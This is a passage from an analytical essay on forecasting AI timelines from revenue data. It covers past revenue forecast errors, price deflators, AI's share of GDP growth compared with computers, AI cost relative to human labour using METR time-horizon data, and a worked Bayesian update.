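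| Todd for frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |
| OpenAI's internal target, November 2026 | About $60 billion | About $50 billion |

The survey is the most informative of these because the same 421 people also forecast benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but only about half the actual figure on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an old figure for OpenAI and so gave the starting revenue as $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct starting point, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion.

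Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The superforecasters' revenue forecast of $90 billion for the end of 2026 was already too low in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress to advanced AI, also put revenue too low, even though overall progress has been slower than it described. Todd says revenue is the one quantity he may have been too optimistic about himself. With OpenAI at $50 billion, the other companies would have to earn $175 billion for his median forecast to be correct.

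The companies' own forecasts were also too low. According to The Information, they once "optimistically" projected $85 billion of combined revenue for 2027. Erdil says in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that he had expected the leading companies' revenue to grow more slowly than it did.

More recent misses have been shortfalls. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) noted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below an earlier projection. In November, the company fell about 20 percent short of its own target.

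A forecaster who relied on slow revenue growth in 2024 should have shortened their timelines somewhat by mid-2026. The record of forecast errors is weaker support for extrapolating today's growth rate, because most of the errors come from the same two years and the same two companies. They amount to little more than one surprise that several groups of forecasters shared.

### Whether modest revenue can hide fast progress

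Whenever AI revenue disappoints, people with short timelines can reply that volume grew faster than revenue because prices fell. If the quality-adjusted price of AI falls 71 percent a year, OpenAI's two months of flat revenue would correspond to a 23 percent rise in volume. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the rise would be 53 percent. Zhu's index was roughly flat in the first half of 2026, so using it would imply little or no rise.

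Modest revenue is weak evidence that AI has stopped spreading or improving, but it is still evidence. A forecaster who shortens their timelines when revenue triples has to lengthen them when it stalls, because the two results can't both support short timelines. Falling prices are a reason to make both changes smaller.

The argument is also less needed than it was in 2023, when someone could reasonably say that AI mattered much more than its sales suggested. The industry now earns close to $200 billion a year, so people now disagree about what happens next.

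### What the extra volume is worth

The opposite view is that revenue needs no adjustment, because it already measures what buyers will pay. When a price falls, buyers add uses that weren't worth the old price, and counting those uses at the old price overstates their value.

Suppose a firm buys 10 AI-written reports at $1 each. The price then falls to $0.10 and the firm buys 100, so revenue stays at $10. Each of the 90 extra reports is worth at least $0.10 to the firm, or it wouldn't have bought them, and less than $1, or it would have bought them before. Together they are worth between $9 and $90. If demand has an elasticity of 1 throughout, they are worth $10 × ln(10), or about $23. Nominal revenue shows none of this gain, and valuing the extra reports at the old price overstates the gain about fourfold.

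In software development, much of the extra output may be worth little. AI Forecast Ledger summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. In such a firm, token counts and deflated spending would rise, but customers would see no difference.

Yet buyers are spending more dollars, not just using more tokens. *Three things ‘experts’ got wrong about AI*, from the business expense company Ramp, recalls predictions that spending would level off as tokens became cheap. Instead, average monthly spending on tokens through Ramp grew 13-fold. Firms can waste money for a while, but growth this large is hard to explain if the extra use is nearly worthless to them.

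Nominal revenue is the right measure for a threshold like Erdil's, because he compares what people pay for AI with what they pay for labour, both in current dollars. Deflating only the AI revenue would make the threshold look much closer than it is.

### From volume to economic growth

Volume growth on its own also predicts little. American businesses bought almost 1,600 times as much computing in 2010 as in 1978, and the economy did not start growing at transformative rates. A simple formula shows why, and joins the arguments about price, value and volume:

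contribution to GDP growth ≈ share of spending × growth of volume

Revenue determines the share, and revenue and price together determine volume growth. When volume grows fast, its growth should be measured in log points, because a percentage would value the whole increase at the old price. This is the same mistake as counting all 90 extra reports at $1. In that example, spending times log growth gives the $23 exactly.

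Computers provide a test. In 1995–99, US business spending on them grew 0.096 log points a year and their price fell 0.277, so volume grew 0.373. Landefeld and Grimm calculated that quality improvement in PCs of 25.6 percentage points a year added at most a quarter of a point to GDP growth, which implies that PCs made up about 0.98 percent of spending. Multiplying that share by 0.373 gives 0.37 percentage points a year, the same contribution to GDP growth that they report. The match to the second decimal is partly luck, because the quarter of a point is a rounded upper limit.

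For 1973–95 they report a contribution of 0.16 points. Volume grew about 0.275 log points a year for most of that period, which implies an average share of 0.6 percent. A lower share makes sense for these earlier years, when businesses had fewer computers.

Without an adjustment for falling prices, computers would have added only about 0.09 percentage points a year to GDP growth in the late 1990s. The adjustment quadruples their contribution, but it is still small compared with total GDP growth of 4.15 percent. Growth had been 2.78 percent in 1973–95, and computers account for 0.21 points of the 1.37-point rise.

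The next table applies the formula to AI. The second column uses the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's deflated revenue in 2025. The third uses their average share of world spending that year, about 0.014 percent if revenue grew steadily and the world economy was worth $107 trillion, as Erdil's wage figures imply. The last two columns assume the same volume growth but larger shares. The fourth uses 0.1 percent, which is around where You and Bye put the whole generative AI market's share of the world economy in August 2026. Dividing $200 billion by $107 trillion instead gives nearly 0.2 percent, which would nearly double the figures in that column.

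| Deflator | Growth of volume (log points) | Contribution in 2025 (percentage points) | At a 0.1 percent share | At a 1 percent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Hedonic index, unweighted | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Hedonic index, weighted by tokens | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Fixed-score cost | 4.1 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 4.1 |

Estimates of AI volume differ by a factor of twelve depending on the deflator, but estimates of its contribution to growth differ by a factor of only 2.6. AI's share of the economy matters more, and it was so small in 2025 that AI hardly affected world growth directly under any deflator. At a share of 1 percent, about what computers had in the late 1990s, the same growth in volume would add 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points a year to world growth, which is normally about 3 percent.

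AI could also keep adding to growth after its revenue levelled off. If its share stayed at 1 percent and prices kept falling 71 percent a year, rising volume would add at least 1.2 points a year. Computers added much less at that share because their prices fell more slowly. AI would add ten points a year only if volume kept growing 16-fold a year while AI's share reached 3.6 percent, or about $3.9 trillion. Chip supply may well make that combination impossible.

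The formula leaves out several factors. GDP counts final products, and much AI use is an input to something else, so the gain appears only if the buyer produces more or charges less. If AI replaces a service that people used to pay for, the loss of that service offsets part of AI's contribution. Imports matter too. Landefeld and Grimm note that falling computer prices might have almost no net effect on measured GDP in a country that imports its computers.

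The formula's largest omission is AI's indirect effect on growth. If AI speeds up research or makes other workers more productive, this effect could far exceed the industry's own share. Official statistics may not show such gains. In 2000, about 20 percent of US GDP was still estimated with methods that assume little or no productivity growth, and replacing those methods for banking alone raised measured growth by 0.05 percentage points a year. The formula also leaves out investment in AI chips, some of which the statistics miss too. Epoch AI estimates that US growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported because the accounts leave out value created by companies such as Nvidia that design chips but don't manufacture them.

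### The cost of AI relative to human labour

Erdil's $20 trillion is a good threshold only if AI costs about as much as the people it replaces. If AI did all the same remote work at 3 percent of the cost, and nobody bought any more of that work, revenue would be $600 billion. Full automation could then arrive when the industry's sales were only about three times what they are now. Erdil, however, expects that when AI first automates everything, it will need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces, and will therefore start out expensive.

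The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that costs are already rising for the longest tasks, based on a METR chart of how model performance improves with spending. METR expresses performance as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Dividing the money spent by the time horizon gives an hourly rate, which can be compared with about $120 for a human software engineer.

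The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical, but far more near the limit of what they could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its longest horizon, an hour and a half. Ord concluded that the trend in time horizons may show what is possible well before it is affordable. He also noted that the OpenAI prices were rough, because METR had estimated them from an older model.

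A later reply used METR's data on individual tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. When models succeeded on tasks near their time horizon, they typically cost about 3 percent as much as a person, and that ratio did not rise over time. Even when the reply counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, the length of the tasks that models could do half the time doubled about every three months.

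Much of the disagreement arises because Ord divides the budget a model needs to reach a given horizon by the horizon itself. That budget depends partly on much longer tasks, so the division overstates the cost of an hour of work. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a budget of more than $10 per task.

The reply makes the stronger argument about the trend, but its figure of 3 percent of the human cost is too low for finished work because it leaves out failed attempts and checking. At a 50 percent success rate, a firm needs two attempts on average, which raises the figure to about 6 percent if failures cost the same. If checking two attempts at a one-hour task takes ten minutes in all, the total rises to about 23 percent, most of it for the checker's time.

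A firm's AI bill can rise while the ratio of AI costs to an engineer's wages stays constant. At a ratio of 3 percent, AI does a one-hour task for $3.60 and a 16-hour task for $57.60. A firm that moves from the first to the second pays 16 times as much per task and still saves 97 percent of the engineer's wages.

### Which series to watch

A forecaster can follow these series every quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) describes a public source of data on revenue, usage and spending on computing. The patterns in the table are judgements about what each view implies.

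| Series | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of the leading developers | Keeps tripling each year or nearly so | Growth falls to 50 percent a year, then 20 to 30 percent |
| AI's share of world spending | Passes 1 percent before 2030 | Levels off below 1 percent |
| Quality-adjusted price, weighted by sales | Falls fast | Also falls fast |
| Paying users and kinds of work | New kinds of work with each generation of models | Most growth stays in coding and chat |
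| Cost relative to human labour, including checking | Stays low as tasks get longer | Rises as tasks get longer |
| Speed of AI research | Keeps increasing as AI does more of it | Returns to its earlier pace |

The price series is the least useful for distinguishing the two views. Computers became steadily cheaper for decades without transforming the economy, so a falling price is about equally likely under either view and should seldom change a forecast much by itself.

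To turn new data into a revised forecast:

1. Write down the probability of each view before the data arrive.
2. Choose a result to look for, and estimate how likely it is under each view.
3. When the result is known, multiply each view's probability by the likelihood of that result, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. For each further series, ask how likely its result is given the results already counted.

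### A worked update

The probabilities here are invented. A forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 (the short view) and a 70 percent chance that it arrives later or never (the long view). Her first test is whether combined revenue at least triples in the next twelve months. She gives this a 60 percent chance if the short view is right and a 30 percent chance if the long view is right.

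If revenue triples, she multiplies her prior probability of each view by the chance of tripling under that view. This gives 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for the short view and 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for the long view, so her probability of the short view rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.39, or 46 percent. If revenue does not triple, the products are 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 and 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, and her probability of the short view falls to 0.12 ÷ 0.61, or 20 percent.

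Next she looks at the price. She thinks a fall of at least 70 percent has a 60 percent chance under the short view and a 50 percent chance under the long one, whatever happened to revenue. If the price does fall that much, her probability for the short view rises from 46 to 51 percent after a tripling of revenue. After a disappointing year for revenue, it rises only from 20 to 23 percent, so the fall in price offsets little of the effect of weak revenue.

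She could easily count the revenue twice by treating volume as separate evidence. Tripled revenue and a 70 percent lower price together mean tenfold growth in volume, so once she has counted the revenue, the only new information in the volume figure is the price. If she decided that tenfold growth was twice as likely under the short view and multiplied that in after the tripling, she would reach 63 percent instead of 51.
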